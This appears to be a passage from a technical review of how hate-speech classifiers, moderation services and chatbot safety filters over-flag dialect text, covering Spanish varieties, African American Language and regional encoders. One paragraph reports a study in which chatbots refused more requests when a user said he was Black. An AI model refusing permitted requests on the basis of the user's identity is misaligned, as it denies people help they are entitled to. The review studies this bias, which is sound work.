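The xenophobia tweets differ in the groups they discuss as well as in variety. Those from Spain concern immigrants from Latin America and parts of Africa, while those from Latin America concern Venezuelans in nearby countries. The team searched with 72 keywords specific to immigration in Spain, 18 specific to Latin America and 26 general ones. Most of the keywords were nationalities, country names and nicknames. A classifier trained on tweets from Spain may therefore miss abuse of Venezuelans in Peru because it has seen few tweets about them, even if it has no trouble with the Spanish.

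The misogyny comparison has a similar problem. Of the 3,596 Latin American tweets available, 2,000 apparently came from a Mexican dataset that used its own keywords and a single annotator. The tweets from Spain came from a different project, so part of the 18-point loss may reflect how the two projects chose and labelled their tweets. "Latin America" also means mostly Mexico in this task, while in the other it means the area around Ecuador.

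The results are good evidence that a classifier trained on data from one region can fail on data from another, which a platform needs to know before it launches in a new country. They are weaker evidence that the variety of Spanish causes the failure.

### A classifier trained on Argentine comments

Pérez and colleagues compared an encoder trained on local data with general language models. Their data consists of Twitter comments, written in River Plate Spanish, on stories from Argentine news outlets. Three annotators judged each comment. The team looked for hatred of four groups: women, LGBTI people, ethnic groups and immigrants, and the poor. Of the 5,670 test comments, 479 (8.45%) were hateful.

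BETO was further pretrained on five million unlabelled local comments, then trained on about 36,000 labelled ones. The language models GPT-3.5, Mixtral and Aya received only a definition, 12 worked examples and a note that the tweets were in Rioplatense Spanish. The table gives averages over the four groups, in percent.

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BETO, trained on local comments | 72.9 | 56.3 | 63.5 |
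| GPT-3.5 | 39.2 | 61.2 | 47.8 |
| Mixtral | 25.1 | 83.8 | 38.6 |
| Aya | 11.9 | 93.0 | 21.2 |

The language models caught more of the hateful comments but flagged far more harmless ones. About six in ten of GPT-3.5's flags were wrong, compared with fewer than three in ten of BETO's. BETO had thousands of times as many labelled examples, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of knowing the variety from the effect of knowing the annotators' standards. All three language models are several generations old, and current ones would probably do better.

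GPT-3.5 scored higher than BETO at detecting hatred of LGBTI people, with an F1 of 49.9 against 45.7. The team reports the difference as significant, but there were only 88 comments of this kind and the margins of error (±4.4 and ±5.1) overlap.

Some comments were hard to classify because their meaning depended on the news story. One told a trans footballer *ponga huevos*, roughly "show some balls". Argentine fans shout this at any player, but here it mocked a trans woman. BETO missed it. GPT-3.5 and Mixtral caught it but missed a similar remark about the same player. They also misread *gaver*, a vulgar word with its syllables reversed, as a slur against Peruvians.

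To see whether regional words caused errors, the team marked comments that contained a term from an online dictionary of Argentine expressions. All three models did better on these comments. BETO's average F1 was 0.60 on comments with a regional word and 0.48 on the rest, and GPT-3.5's was 0.50 and 0.37. Many of the marked words were slurs, such as *villero*, for people from shanty towns, and a slur makes hatred easier to detect once a model knows it.

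Part of this difference comes from how F1 is calculated, because F1 rises with the share of hateful comments even if a model's error rates stay the same. About 16% of the comments with regional words were hateful, compared with about 9% of the whole dataset, which alone would raise BETO's F1 from about 0.64 to 0.68. Pérez and colleagues don't report how often the models flagged harmless comments with regional words, which would show the problem with *boludo*. The study covers only one variety, so it can't show a gap between varieties.

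### Where the labelled posts come from

Most Spanish-speaking countries have no dataset like the Argentine one. *From Languages to Geographies* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 75 hate-speech datasets in eight languages. Seven were in Spanish, with 48,861 labelled items, compared with 29 datasets and 623,272 items in English.

Locations attached to tweets or given in user profiles showed where users lived for 13,273 Spanish tweets from four datasets. Most of these users were in Chile and Spain, which were overrepresented compared with their numbers of native speakers and of Facebook and Instagram users. Colombia, Venezuela and Peru were underrepresented. Poorer countries tended to have too little data, as they do in web corpora.

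A country's share of Twitter users only partly explains its share of the Spanish hate-speech data. The correlation between the two was 0.43, compared with 0.99 for English. Many Spanish datasets focus on one country. A Chilean team, Arango Monnar and colleagues, collected 9,834 tweets by searching for Chilean hate words. These make up a fifth of all the Spanish items, although Chile has about 4% of native Spanish speakers. Three Chileans labelled the tweets, with separate categories for hate speech, insults and profanity. These categories could help with a word like *weón*, which Chileans use both as an insult and as "mate", because a classifier can learn that swearing is not always hateful.

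HOMO-MEX, a Mexican dataset of similar size, has 11,000 tweets that contain nouns referring to LGBT+ people. Eleven Mexicans and one Colombian labelled them, with moderate agreement (a kappa of 0.43). Tonneau and colleagues could count only tweets from users they could locate, so their method may understate Mexico's share. *MexHat* (Tlelo-Coyotecatl and Escalante, 2026) added about 1,000 Mexican video clips, labelled as hateful, offensive or neither.

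Tonneau and colleagues expect classifiers in countries with little data to both miss local slurs that are rare in their training data and wrongly flag words that are offensive only elsewhere. They did not run any classifiers to test this prediction.

### One task in nineteen countries

HOMO-LAT 2025, a competition in which teams built systems for the same data, comes closer to isolating the effect of country. *Overview of HOMO-LAT at IberLEF 2025* (Bel-Enguix, Gómez-Adorno and colleagues, 2025) describes a collection of Reddit posts from 19 Latin American countries. Each post contains a word referring to LGBTQ+ people, and systems had to classify the post's attitude towards it as negative, neutral or positive. A negative post is therefore not necessarily hate speech.

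All the labelled training posts came from Argentina, Chile, Colombia and Mexico. The first test used 3,588 new posts from these countries, and the second used 5,475 from the other fifteen countries. All the posts came from the same website and had the same kinds of label, which removes several of the differences in the study by Castillo-López and colleagues. The fifteen new countries may not be equally represented, since ODESIA's page describing the dataset, *HOMO-LAT-2025* (2025), names only Bolivia, the Dominican Republic, Peru and Uruguay among them.

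Six teams entered both tests. Their macro-F1 was on average 0.04 lower in the new countries, with changes ranging from a gain of 0.003 to a loss of 0.104. All the scores were low, and the best system scored 0.530 in the training countries and 0.509 in the new ones.

The system in *CogniCIC at HOMO-LAT 2025* (Macias, Soto and colleagues, 2025) scored 0.436 in the training countries and 0.439 in new ones, yet the paper reports that performance fell by more than 10 points on unseen dialects. This may refer to the drop from 0.538 on validation posts held back from training. That drop was as large in the training countries, so new dialects can't explain it.

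The winning system, described in *PLD at HOMO-LAT 2025* (Olivert-Iserte, Caballero-García-Alcaide and Guijarro-Martínez, 2025), translated every post into English with GPT-4o-mini, partly so that posts from the new countries would differ less from the training posts. Its score fell by only 0.021, but the system also trained on paraphrases and looked up similar labelled posts, so translation may not explain the small drop.

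*SINAI-UGPLN at HOMO-LAT 2025* (Toapanta-Bernabé, García-Cumbreras and colleagues, 2025) describes the second-place system, which used RoBERTuito, an encoder pretrained on Spanish tweets. Its macro-F1 fell from 0.526 to 0.480, but its accuracy fell only from 61.5% to 60.1%. Macro-F1 gives every class equal weight, including the rare positive posts, so most of the drop probably came from the rarer classes.

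Toapanta-Bernabé and colleagues also added a marker to each post that contained a word from a list of slurs. *No seas marica, ven a jugar* ("don't be a *marica*, come and play") gets the marker even if a friend wrote it. They report that removing the marker lowered the score on development posts from 0.460 to 0.445, but the same encoder scored 0.462 without any of their additions (the marker, the country label and the artificial training posts). The marker therefore has no clear benefit.

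### Variety, topic, target and year

Apart from HOMO-LAT, the Spanish datasets differ in much more than their country.

| Posts | Targets of the abuse | How researchers found the posts | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain, 2,500 tweets | immigrants from Latin America and Africa | names and nicknames of groups | June to August 2022 |
| Ecuador and nearby, 1,500 tweets | Venezuelan immigrants | names and nicknames of groups | June to August 2022 |
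| Argentina, news comments | women, LGBTI people, ethnic groups and immigrants, the poor | replies to news outlets | includes the pandemic |
| Chile, 9,834 tweets | women, immigrants, minorities | Chilean hate words | before mid-2022 |
| Mexico, 11,000 tweets | LGBT+ people | nouns for LGBT+ people | about a decade |

If a classifier trained on Mexican tweets about gay people fails on Argentine comments about the poor, the cause could be the new variety, the new target or both. The year of the posts also matters. The Argentine comments include abuse of Chinese people over the coronavirus, which would be less common in posts from 2026. Macias and colleagues cite a study of Mexican Twitter between 2011 and 2021, which found that the negativity of both slurs and neutral terms for LGBT+ people rose or fell over the decade. A classifier trained on tweets from 2012 may therefore misread the same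 word in tweets from the same country ten years later.

Scores from different tasks don't show which variety is harder to classify. The best system on Mexican tweets had a macro-F1 of 0.914, according to ODESIA's *Homo-MEX 2024*, and the best HOMO-LAT system scored 0.530 on countries that include Mexico. The Mexican task asks whether a tweet is hateful, harmless or unrelated to LGBT+ people, which is probably easier than judging a Reddit user's attitude, as HOMO-LAT requires.

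Two studies have a wider scope but leave this problem open. *When Does Hate Transfer?* (2026) trained classifiers in each of 14 languages and tested them on all the others, so it compares languages rather than varieties of Spanish. De Grazia, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Classification*, collected 828 videos in Peninsular and Latin American Spanish and analysed which varieties appear, but their experiments compare types of input, such as text and images, and levels of detail in the labels.

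Researchers could separate the causes by using a second dataset from the country where they trained the classifier. Suppose a classifier trained on tweets from Spain has these invented scores:

| Test set | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Spain, same project as the training tweets | 0.85 |
| Spain, different project, targets and year | 0.72 |
| Mexico, collected in the same way as the second set | 0.68 |

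Of the 0.17 drop from 0.85 to 0.68, 0.13 also occurs within Spain. That leaves 0.04 for the change of country, and some of this may come from differences in what people in the two countries argue about rather than from dialect.

A paired test would control for subject, but the right moderation label can change with the country, as it does for *fregar*, whereas the right passage in a search test stays the same when the question changes from Peninsular to Peruvian wording. People from each country would therefore have to write and label their own version of every post, and researchers would need to report false positives and false negatives separately. The posts should include friendly uses of words such as *boludo* and *marica*, because a classifier that always flags these words would score well on a test that contains them only as insults.

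## Why harmless dialect text gets flagged

When a filter removes a friendly *boludo*, the mistake often began with the people who collected and labelled its training posts. Researchers have followed this kind of mistake most closely in English, for African American Language (AAL). It develops in four steps:

1. Dataset builders find posts by searching for offensive words, some of which speakers of the variety also use harmlessly.
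2. Annotators who don't speak the variety mark harmless posts as offensive.
3. The classifier learns the variety's features as signs of abuse.
4. The platform applies the same threshold to everyone's posts.

The quality filters that choose pages for a pretraining corpus fail in a similar way.

### From wrong labels to wrong flags

Let *h* be the share of posts that are really harmful and *m* the share of harmless posts that annotators mark as harmful by mistake. If the annotators also recognise every harmful post, the share of posts with a harmful label is

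h + (1 − h) m

Suppose 10% of posts are harmful in both the standard and a regional variety. Annotators wrongly label 10% of the harmless standard posts and 35% of the harmless regional ones as harmful. In total, 19% of the standard posts and 41.5% of the regional posts are then labeled harmful.

A classifier trained on these labels gives a regional post a higher probability of harm than a standard post, based on dialect alone. If both posts contain a mild swear word that triples the odds of a harmful label, the probability rises to 0.41 for the standard post and 0.68 for the regional one. With a threshold of 0.5, the platform removes only the regional post.

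Testing won't reveal the problem if the same annotators labelled the test posts, because the classifier gets credit for every mistake it copies.

### Two studies from 2019

Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained a simple classifier on each of five sets of labelled English tweets. They then ran the classifiers on 1.1 million "black-aligned" and 14.5 million "white-aligned" tweets. These came from people whose writing mostly resembled that of Black or white Americans, according to a model built from tweet locations and census data. The table shows how many of these tweets the classifiers placed in the main abusive classes.

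| Training data | Class | Black-aligned | White-aligned | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy, 2016 | sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% | 1.7 |
| Waseem, 2016 | sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% | 2.0 |
| Davidson and others, 2017 | hate speech | 4.9% | 1.9% | 2.6 |
| Davidson and others, 2017 | offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% | 2.7 |
| Golbeck and others, 2017 | harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.4 |
| Founta and others, 2018 | hate speech | 11.1% | 6.1% | 1.8 |
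| Founta and others, 2018 | abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% | 2.2 |

The only class with a significant difference in the other direction was racism in the first dataset, where most of the racist examples were anti-Muslim.

Part of the gap comes from how researchers collected the tweets. Four of the five datasets began with keyword searches, and the fifth added tweets found by keyword to a random sample. The 2017 dataset drew on a public list of hate terms, and AAL is overrepresented in it because some listed terms that are common in AAL were also common on Twitter.

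African Americans typically use the n-word with the ending *-a* innocuously, but the classifier trained on the 2017 data called over 99% of tweets with this word hateful or offensive, whichever group they came from. This affected black-aligned tweets more, because the word appeared in 2.25% of them and 0.15% of white-aligned ones. Words like this can't explain the whole gap, since this word and a common sexist insult together appeared in at most 4% of black-aligned tweets, while the classifier flagged 22% of all black-aligned tweets. Davidson and colleagues suspect that more innocuous features of AAL also raise the scores.

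Nobody had labelled these 16 million tweets, so the team could not count false positives. They acknowledge that one group of tweets may contain more abuse than the other, and that the model that sorted the tweets may rely on some of the same words as the abuse classifiers.

The second study, *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019), tested classifiers on labelled tweets from the 2017 and 2018 datasets in the table above, so it could count false positives. In the 2017 data, the probability that a tweet was in AAL correlated at 0.42 with the label "offensive".

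| Training and test data | Variety of the tweets | Accuracy | Other tweets wrongly called offensive or abusive | Other tweets wrongly called harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | AAL | 94.3% | 46.3% | 1.1% |
| 2017 | white-aligned | 87.5% | 9.0% | 7.9% |
| 2018 | AAL | 81.4% | 26.0% | 4.2% |
| 2018 | white-aligned | 82.7% | 4.5% | 30.5% |

The 2017 classifier was more accurate on AAL tweets than on white-aligned tweets, but it wrongly labeled 46.3% of the non-offensive AAL tweets as offensive. It made errors on only 5.7% of all AAL tweets, so annotators can have labeled at most about 12% of them (5.7/46.3) non-offensive. The 46.3% may therefore be based on few tweets, but there is a gap in the same direction in the 2018 data.

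The last column shows the opposite error, which was more common for white-aligned tweets. (In the 2018 data it includes spam that the classifier took for normal tweets.)

Sap and colleagues also ran the 2017 classifier on 5.4 million tweets by people who had reported their race in a survey, so this comparison didn't depend on a model guessing the dialect. On average, the classifier gave tweets by African American authors a 20.0% probability of being "offensive", compared with 13.5% for tweets by white authors. The gap was larger when the team sorted tweets by dialect (38.7% against 18.5%). That would make sense if the classifier reacts to AAL, because many African Americans don't write in it all the time.

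### Telling annotators the dialect

To test whether annotators' ignorance of the dialect affects their labels, Sap and colleagues asked crowdworkers about 1,351 tweets from the same two datasets. One group saw only the tweet. A second also saw the tweet's likely dialect and was told to treat it as a clue to the author's race. The third was told to consider the author's likely race. Each tweet received five ratings in each condition. The table shows the answers for AAL tweets.

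| Information given | Offensive to anyone: yes | Offensive to anyone: maybe | Offensive to anyone: no | Offensive to you: yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.5% | 25.1% | 32.3% | 26.9% |
| Likely dialect | 33.1% | 22.7% | 44.1% | 23.2% |
| Likely race | 30.1% | 28.4% | 41.4% | 18.0% |

With either kind of information, annotators were significantly less likely to say that an AAL tweet could offend someone. Only information about race significantly changed how offensive the annotators personally found the tweets.

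The experiment shows that the labels depend on what annotators know, but it doesn't show which labels are right. Three quarters of the workers were white, and some may have given milder ratings to avoid seeming prejudiced. Nearly a third of the answers were still "yes" after the workers learned the dialect or race, so better instructions would probably remove only part of the problem.

Annotators' beliefs are also linked to how they rate text. In a 2022 study led by Sap, annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American Language as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic, according to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026). Such annotators would cause over-flagging of Black people's posts and also leave them poorly protected from abuse.

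Expert annotators don't necessarily solve the problem. Feminist and anti-racism activists labelled the second dataset in Davidson's comparison, and a classifier trained on it still flagged black-aligned tweets as sexist twice as often as white-aligned ones. In the 2018 dataset, 48% of the annotators were in Venezuela, so some may have had trouble with English.

### Are the flagged posts really harmless?

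Some posts that look like false alarms may offend members of the group. Davidson and colleagues raise a version of this problem with the n-word. A filter that never treats the *-a* form as offensive will also let through posts in which a white user aims the word at a Black user.

The best evidence on this objection comes from members of the communities concerned. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) used 300 English posts, each containing one of three slurs that some Black people, gay people or women have reclaimed. At least five members of the relevant community judged each post, assuming that its author belonged to the community too. By their labels, about 59% of the posts used the slur in a reclaimed sense and the rest were derogatory.

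So a filter that ignored these slurs would leave up a good deal of abuse. But the 41% doesn't estimate the rate in ordinary conversation, because about half of the posts came from collections made for research on hate speech or toxicity. It may also be too high, because annotators could choose only pride, solidarity within the group, or "neither", and Chance and Chang counted every "neither" as derogatory. Those posts could include some that merely discuss the word.

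Topic may explain another part of the gap. *Examining Racial Bias in an Online Abuse Corpus with Structural Topic Modeling* (Davidson and Bhattacharya, 2020) reanalysed the 2018 dataset and found that some topics were both strongly associated with AAL and often labelled abusive.

When Sap and colleagues tested Perspective, Google's toxicity service, it gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and the African American Language (AAL) version, "I saw his ass yesterday", a score of 95%. AAL speakers understand both sentences as harmless.

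### Commercial services

Many websites use outside moderation services instead of training their own classifiers. One such service, Perspective, processed 500 million requests a day in 2021, and its clients included the *New York Times*. For *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues tested Perspective and four other services in 2024 with over five million queries, using four English datasets of hateful and harmless text.

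Two members of the team then classified the reasons for 928 false alarms from two of these datasets. The first two columns of figures below show each service's false positive rate. The other columns show what share of the classified false alarms involved dialect, involved reclaimed language, or turned out to be hateful.

| Service | Long comments | Short posts | Dialect | Reclaimed language | Hateful after all |
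|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5% | 44.2% | 7% | 6% | 3% |
| Google | 58.4% | 76.8% | 1% | 0% | 3% |
| Microsoft | 20.4% | 61.2% | 6% | 4% | 2% |
| OpenAI | 17.1% | 41.1% | 7% | 10% | 10% |
| Perspective | 3.3% | 42.3% | 5% | 0% | 13% |

Every service flagged a far larger share of harmless short posts than of harmless long comments. Hartmann and colleagues found that the services often relied on words such as "black" or "gay", and that they missed much of the hate speech that contained no such words.

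Dialect speakers may face a high risk of false alarms even though dialect accounts for few of those coded. Its share depends on how much dialect the datasets contain, and the team didn't choose them to measure this. If only 1% of the harmless posts were in AAL and they caused 7% of the false alarms, harmless AAL posts would be flagged at seven times the average rate. The study doesn't report how many of the harmless posts were in dialect, so the actual risk is unknown. The coders may also have missed dialect that a speaker would recognise.

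None of the datasets is in Spanish. In tests with English words for Latin American people, the services in most cases gave slightly lower hate scores than they gave the equivalent words for white people. A Latin American user may therefore face a different problem from an AAL speaker, at least in English.

Since the tests, many platforms have been turning to language models. Perspective will close at the end of December 2026, according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

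### Language models as judges

A language model can classify a post from written instructions, without thousands of labelled examples. This should make it less dependent on one group of annotators, but the evidence so far is mixed.

Faisal, Rahman and Anastasopoulos (2024), in *Dialectal Toxicity Detection*, asked three small models to rate how toxic statements were on a scale from 1 to 5. They used software to turn English statements that people had already rated into 60 varieties from ten groups of languages. Spanish was not among them. On average, the models' ratings agreed with the human ones only 49% of the time. The team measured how well each model coped with dialect by

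consistency = 1 − average of |accuracy on the standard − accuracy on the dialect|

By this measure, the models scored between 91.8% and 98.5%, which suggests that dialect matters less than the models' general disagreement with people. However, the measure compares only totals, so ratings that became wrong because of dialect are offset by ratings that became right. It also doesn't show whether the models overrated or underrated toxicity in dialect.

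Chance and Chang tested four general language models and four moderation systems on the 300 posts with slurs, with Perspective for comparison. Agreement with the community's labels, corrected for chance, ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. On posts with the n-word, it was near or below zero for almost every system. Always answering "reclaimed" would have been right 59% of the time. Only two systems did better, after the researchers added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the instructions.

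WildGuard, one of the moderation systems, flagged every reclaimed post. Its developers built it to check requests to chatbots, so checking posts was an unusual use. All four general models are several generations old, and newer ones may do better.

Better instructions can shift a filter's scores without making it much better at telling harmless from harmful posts. Telling ShieldGemma, another moderation system, that reclaimed language did not violate its policy lowered the average probability of a violation by 0.13 for reclaimed posts, but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones. The F1 score for recognising reclaimed posts rose from 0.45 to 0.64, but the filter also became more likely to miss real abuse.

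### Filters for chatbots and image generators

Companies put safety filters in front of chatbots and image generators to block harmful requests. In *Not Safe for All*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) tested three such filters on requests for images. They used GPT-5.4 to rewrite 2,400 harmless and 2,216 harmful requests in five varieties of English.

| Variety | NSFW-T: harmless requests flagged | NSFW-T: harmful requests caught | OpenAI: harmless requests flagged | OpenAI: harmful requests caught |
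|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American | 15.6% | 71.6% | 0.2% | 30.0% |
| AAL | 32.4% | 88.1% | 0.1% | 26.9% |
| Chicano English | 43.8% | 76.1% | 0.2% | 28.2% |
| Singaporean English | 21.3% | 74.1% | 0.3% | 28.5% |
| Indian English | 15.7% | 69.4% | 0.2% | 29.8% |
| Jamaican English | 8.0% | 73.2% | 0.2% | 25.4% |

NSFW-T, an open filter, flagged 1,050 of the 2,400 harmless requests in Chicano English but only 374 in standard English. For AAL, the share it flagged rose by about 17 percentage points for both harmless and harmful requests, so dialect had much the same effect as a lower threshold. OpenAI's moderation service flagged almost no harmless requests in any variety, but it caught fewer harmful requests in most of the dialects. It also caught fewer in Bavarian than in standard German, and fewer in Egyptian than in standard Arabic.

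To check whether unfamiliar spelling alone caused the false alarms, Kim and colleagues added typing errors to the standard requests until their embeddings had moved as far as those of the dialect versions. This changed NSFW-T's false positive rate by less than half a point. Informal style could still have contributed, because the rewriting added more than dialect. For example, an "unmade bed" became an "unmade bed all messed up", and a "dynamic jump trick" became a "sick jump trick and stuff". The harmless requests described ordinary photos, so the results don't show how OpenAI's service treats friendly swearing.

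Chatbots may even be less cautious with dialect. In *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026), two open chatbots refused fewer requests when the instructions were in AAL or Singaporean English, but more when the user said he was Black.

Chu, Wang and Huang (2026) report in *TWGuard* that developers usually test chatbot filters on a language as a whole rather than on its regional varieties, and they name Spanish as one of the languages affected. In their own test, on Mandarin as people write it in Taiwan, the strongest existing filter blocked about 3.9% of the harmless requests, compared with 0.2% for a filter trained on local data. To build the training data, they ran requests through Perspective and OpenAI's service and used those with low scores as harmless examples. Any local abuse that both services missed could therefore have entered the training data as harmless.

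None of these tests compares varieties of Spanish. The nearest evidence is that misogyny and xenophobia classifiers score lower when researchers move them between Spain and Latin America.

### One percentage point at platform scale

*How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) found that toxic-bert, a widely used open classifier, scored AAL text as 1.8 times as toxic as standard English on average. Ghimire argues that the threshold for removing posts does more harm than the biased scores, because it turns them into removals. But an average doesn't show how many posts cross a threshold. For example, if the average scores were 0.05 for standard English and 0.09 for AAL, few posts in either variety might reach a threshold of 0.5.

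The false positive rate measures this directly, and small differences in it add up because most posts are harmless. Founta and others estimated that between 0.1% and 3% of tweets are abusive, depending on the type of abuse. Suppose that people write 10 million posts a day in each of two varieties, and that the filter catches 80% of the hateful posts in both. It wrongly removes 1% of the harmless posts in variety A and 2% in variety B. If π is the share of hateful posts, the share of removals that are mistakes is

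mistaken share = FPR (1 − π) / [ FPR (1 − π) + 0.8 π ]

| Hateful posts | Correct removals a day, each variety | Wrong removals a day, A | Wrong removals a day, B | Mistaken share, A | Mistaken share, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 240,000 | 97,000 | 194,000 | 29% | 45% |
| 0.5% | 40,000 | 99,500 | 199,000 | 71% | 83% |
| 0.1% | 8,000 | 99,900 | 199,800 | 93% | 96% |

In every row, speakers of B lose nearly 100,000 more harmless posts a day than speakers of A. When hateful posts are rare, most removals in both varieties are mistakes, so a platform needs a very low false positive rate before it can remove posts without human review.

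If the filter's mistakes are independent, someone who writes one harmless post a day has a 26% chance of losing at least one in a month in variety A and a 45% chance in variety B. In practice, the mistakes probably fall mainly on people who often use the words that trigger the filter.

The platform may not notice, because if speakers of B write a tenth as many posts as speakers of A, the overall false positive rate is 1.09%, barely above the rate for A alone.

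Raising the threshold for everyone would leave B's speakers less protected from abuse. Sabadin and colleagues therefore argue that developers should measure both kinds of error together. A separate threshold for B could work if B raises all scores by a similar amount, as AAL seems to do with NSFW-T. But the platform would have to recognise which posts are in B. For Spanish, a classifier that does well on whole documents is close to random on single sentences.

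## Training on more regional text

Moving a filter's threshold reduces one kind of error but increases another, and it doesn't improve search. The alternative is to train the model on more regional text. Pretraining a new encoder takes the most computing power, while fine-tuning an existing one can take less than an hour on one graphics processor.

### A separate encoder for each country

The most direct remedy is to give each country its own model. For *Regionalized models for Spanish language variations based on Twitter*, Tellez, Moctezuma and colleagues (2021) collected Spanish tweets with a known location from 2016 to 2019. Removing retweets and very short messages left 796 million tweets from 26 countries, including Brazil and four others where Spanish isn't an official language. They trained fixed word vectors for each country and another set on all the tweets. For eight countries with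 a lot of text, they also pretrained small encoders to predict hidden words.

The encoders picked up local words. For the gap in *el ___ subió de precio* ("the ___ went up in price"), the Argentine encoder's ten most likely words included *bondi* and *colectivo*, which both mean "bus". The Mexican encoder predicted *celular* for a mobile phone, and the one for Spain predicted *móvil*. Some differences reflected local life rather than different words for the same thing, such as *tacos* in Mexico and *asado* in Argentina after "let's eat".

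The team then removed one of 15 emojis from tweets sent in early 2020 and tested how well 23 models could guess it, one for each of 22 countries and one for all the tweets together. The table shows six countries. The last column gives the range from the worst of the 23 models to the best.

| Country of the test tweets | Tweets for word vectors (millions) | Tweets with a known emoji, for training | Rank of the country's own model | Accuracy, worst to best model |
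|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | 234.2 | 91,500 | 3 | 47.8–49.0% |
| Mexico | 115.5 | 68,400 | 1 | 42.3–43.4% |
| Uruguay | 30.8 | 9,000 | 1 | 43.5–45.7% |
| Peru | 15.4 | 7,900 | 9 | 38.0–42.0% |
| Nicaragua | 3.3 | 3,100 | 18 | 33.7–37.2% |
| El Salvador | 2.7 | 2,500 | 18 | 32.3–39.5% |

A country's own model came first in only seven of the 22 countries. In Mexico and Argentina the choice of model hardly mattered, since about one point separated the best from the worst. In Nicaragua and El Salvador, where it mattered more, the local model did badly and models from larger countries did better. Those local models had little text for their word vectors and few tweets with a known emoji, so it is unclear from this test which shortage caused the poor results.

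The model trained on all the tweets ranked sixth on average, behind the models for the United States, Colombia, Mexico, Chile and Venezuela. Tellez and colleagues take this as evidence that dividing text carefully by region can work better than training on more of it. But their encoders also provide evidence for volume. The Argentine encoder, which had about twice as much training as most of the others, guessed hidden words in Uruguayan and Colombian tweets better than those countries' own encoders did.

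Some places have too little local text to train on. The team found only 8,930 tweets from Equatorial Guinea, and visitors wrote most of the tweets from Puerto Rico. The team left both places out of the emoji test, along with Bolivia and Cuba.

Vectors from different encoders can't be compared, so a search engine with separate encoders also needs a separate index for each one. An index of 14 million passages, with 1,024 four-byte numbers for each, takes about 57 gigabytes. With 21 national encoders, the search engine would have to process every passage 21 times and store about 1.2 terabytes.

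### One encoder for standard and everyday text

A single encoder avoids these costs if its pretraining corpus includes enough non-standard text. *BERnaT* tests this for Basque by pretraining the same kind of encoder on three corpora:

- a standard corpus of 1.2 billion words, mostly from news, Wikipedia and filtered web pages
- a "diverse" corpus of 188 million words from social media and 21 million from books written between the 16th century and 1975
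- both together

The team then fine-tuned each encoder on nine tasks in standard Basque and six in non-standard Basque, such as classifying tweets. The table gives average scores for the largest encoders, which have 355 million parameters. The last column shows one of the six non-standard tasks, the inference test that Bengoetxea and colleagues had put into Basque dialects.

| Pretraining text | Standard tasks | Non-standard tasks | Dialect inference |
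|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.8 | 73.1 | 74.1 |
| Diverse | 74.5 | 71.9 | 63.7 |
| Both | 77.9 | 73.8 | 72.8 |

The encoder trained on the mixture has the best averages, but its whole gain on the standard tasks comes from one task, deciding which words refer to the same person or thing, where the score rose from 58.0 to 69.7. Without that task, it averages 78.9 and the standard encoder 79.2. It did better on five of the six non-standard tasks, by 0.2 to 1.6 points. In the medium and base sizes, with 51 and 124 million parameters, adding diverse text made little difference to the average on either set of tasks.

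The exception among the six is the only direct test of today's dialects. The encoder trained on standard text did best in all three dialects, beating the mixed one by 69.8 to 66.7 in Navarrese. *BERnaT* attributes this to fine-tuning, because every encoder was fine-tuned on 392,000 examples in standard Basque before this test. Mixed training text helped most when fine-tuning data were scarce. Such data are usually scarce for moderation in a small Spanish-speaking country, so a mixed Spanish encoder might be most useful there.

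Adding the diverse text also changed the tokenizer. A tokenizer trained only on standard text split words in the diverse corpus into 1.62 pieces on average, while one trained on both kinds of text split them into 1.45. On standard text the two were almost equal, at 1.29 and 1.30. Each encoder had its own tokenizer, so the scores don't show how much of the gain came from the change in tokenizer.

Training on varied text was also less stable. With the usual settings, the adjustments to the model's weights often grew out of control, so the team had to use a smaller step size.

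Continuing to pretrain an existing encoder on regional text takes less computation than training a new one. Pérez and colleagues did this with BETO, using five million Argentine comments. *DiaLLM* (2026) applies the method to three generative models, using a corpus of 18 varieties of English.

### Fine-tuning on dialect and standard pairs

Contrastive training needs pairs of texts that should have similar embeddings, such as a dialect sentence and its standard translation. Wang, Plank and Litschko (2026), in *Bi-Text Mining Across German Dialects*, tested four multilingual encoders on finding the standard German translation of a dialect sentence among 100,000 standard sentences. They then fine-tuned the encoders on either about 32,000 pairs made by using a Bavarian dictionary to swap single words, or 27,000 sentences that GPT-4o had translated into Bavarian, Low German and Alemannic (Swiss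 German and Swabian). Each run took about half an hour.

The table gives the average MRR over the first ten results.

| Dialect of the query | BM25 | Encoders before fine-tuning | After dictionary pairs | After GPT-4o pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alemannic | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.82 |
| Low German | 0.13 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Bavarian | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.91 |

Before fine-tuning, the encoders scored 0.86 when the query was in English, so they were much better at matching German with English than with German dialects. Fine-tuning on the GPT-4o pairs closed most or all of that gap.

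The dictionary pairs probably helped less because the two sides of each pair shared 82% of their tokens, compared with 19% for the GPT-4o pairs. An encoder can match such pairs from their identical words, so it learns little about the dialect. The Bavarian dictionary also improved results for the other two dialects, perhaps because many respellings are similar across the three.

The Bavarian scores are too high, because GPT-4o also wrote 910 of the 1,000 Bavarian test queries. Wang and colleagues therefore compared the 90 human-written queries with GPT-4o's versions of the same sentences, using the best encoder, BGE-M3:

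| Bavarian queries by | Before | After dictionary pairs | After GPT-4o pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| people | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4o | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.87 |

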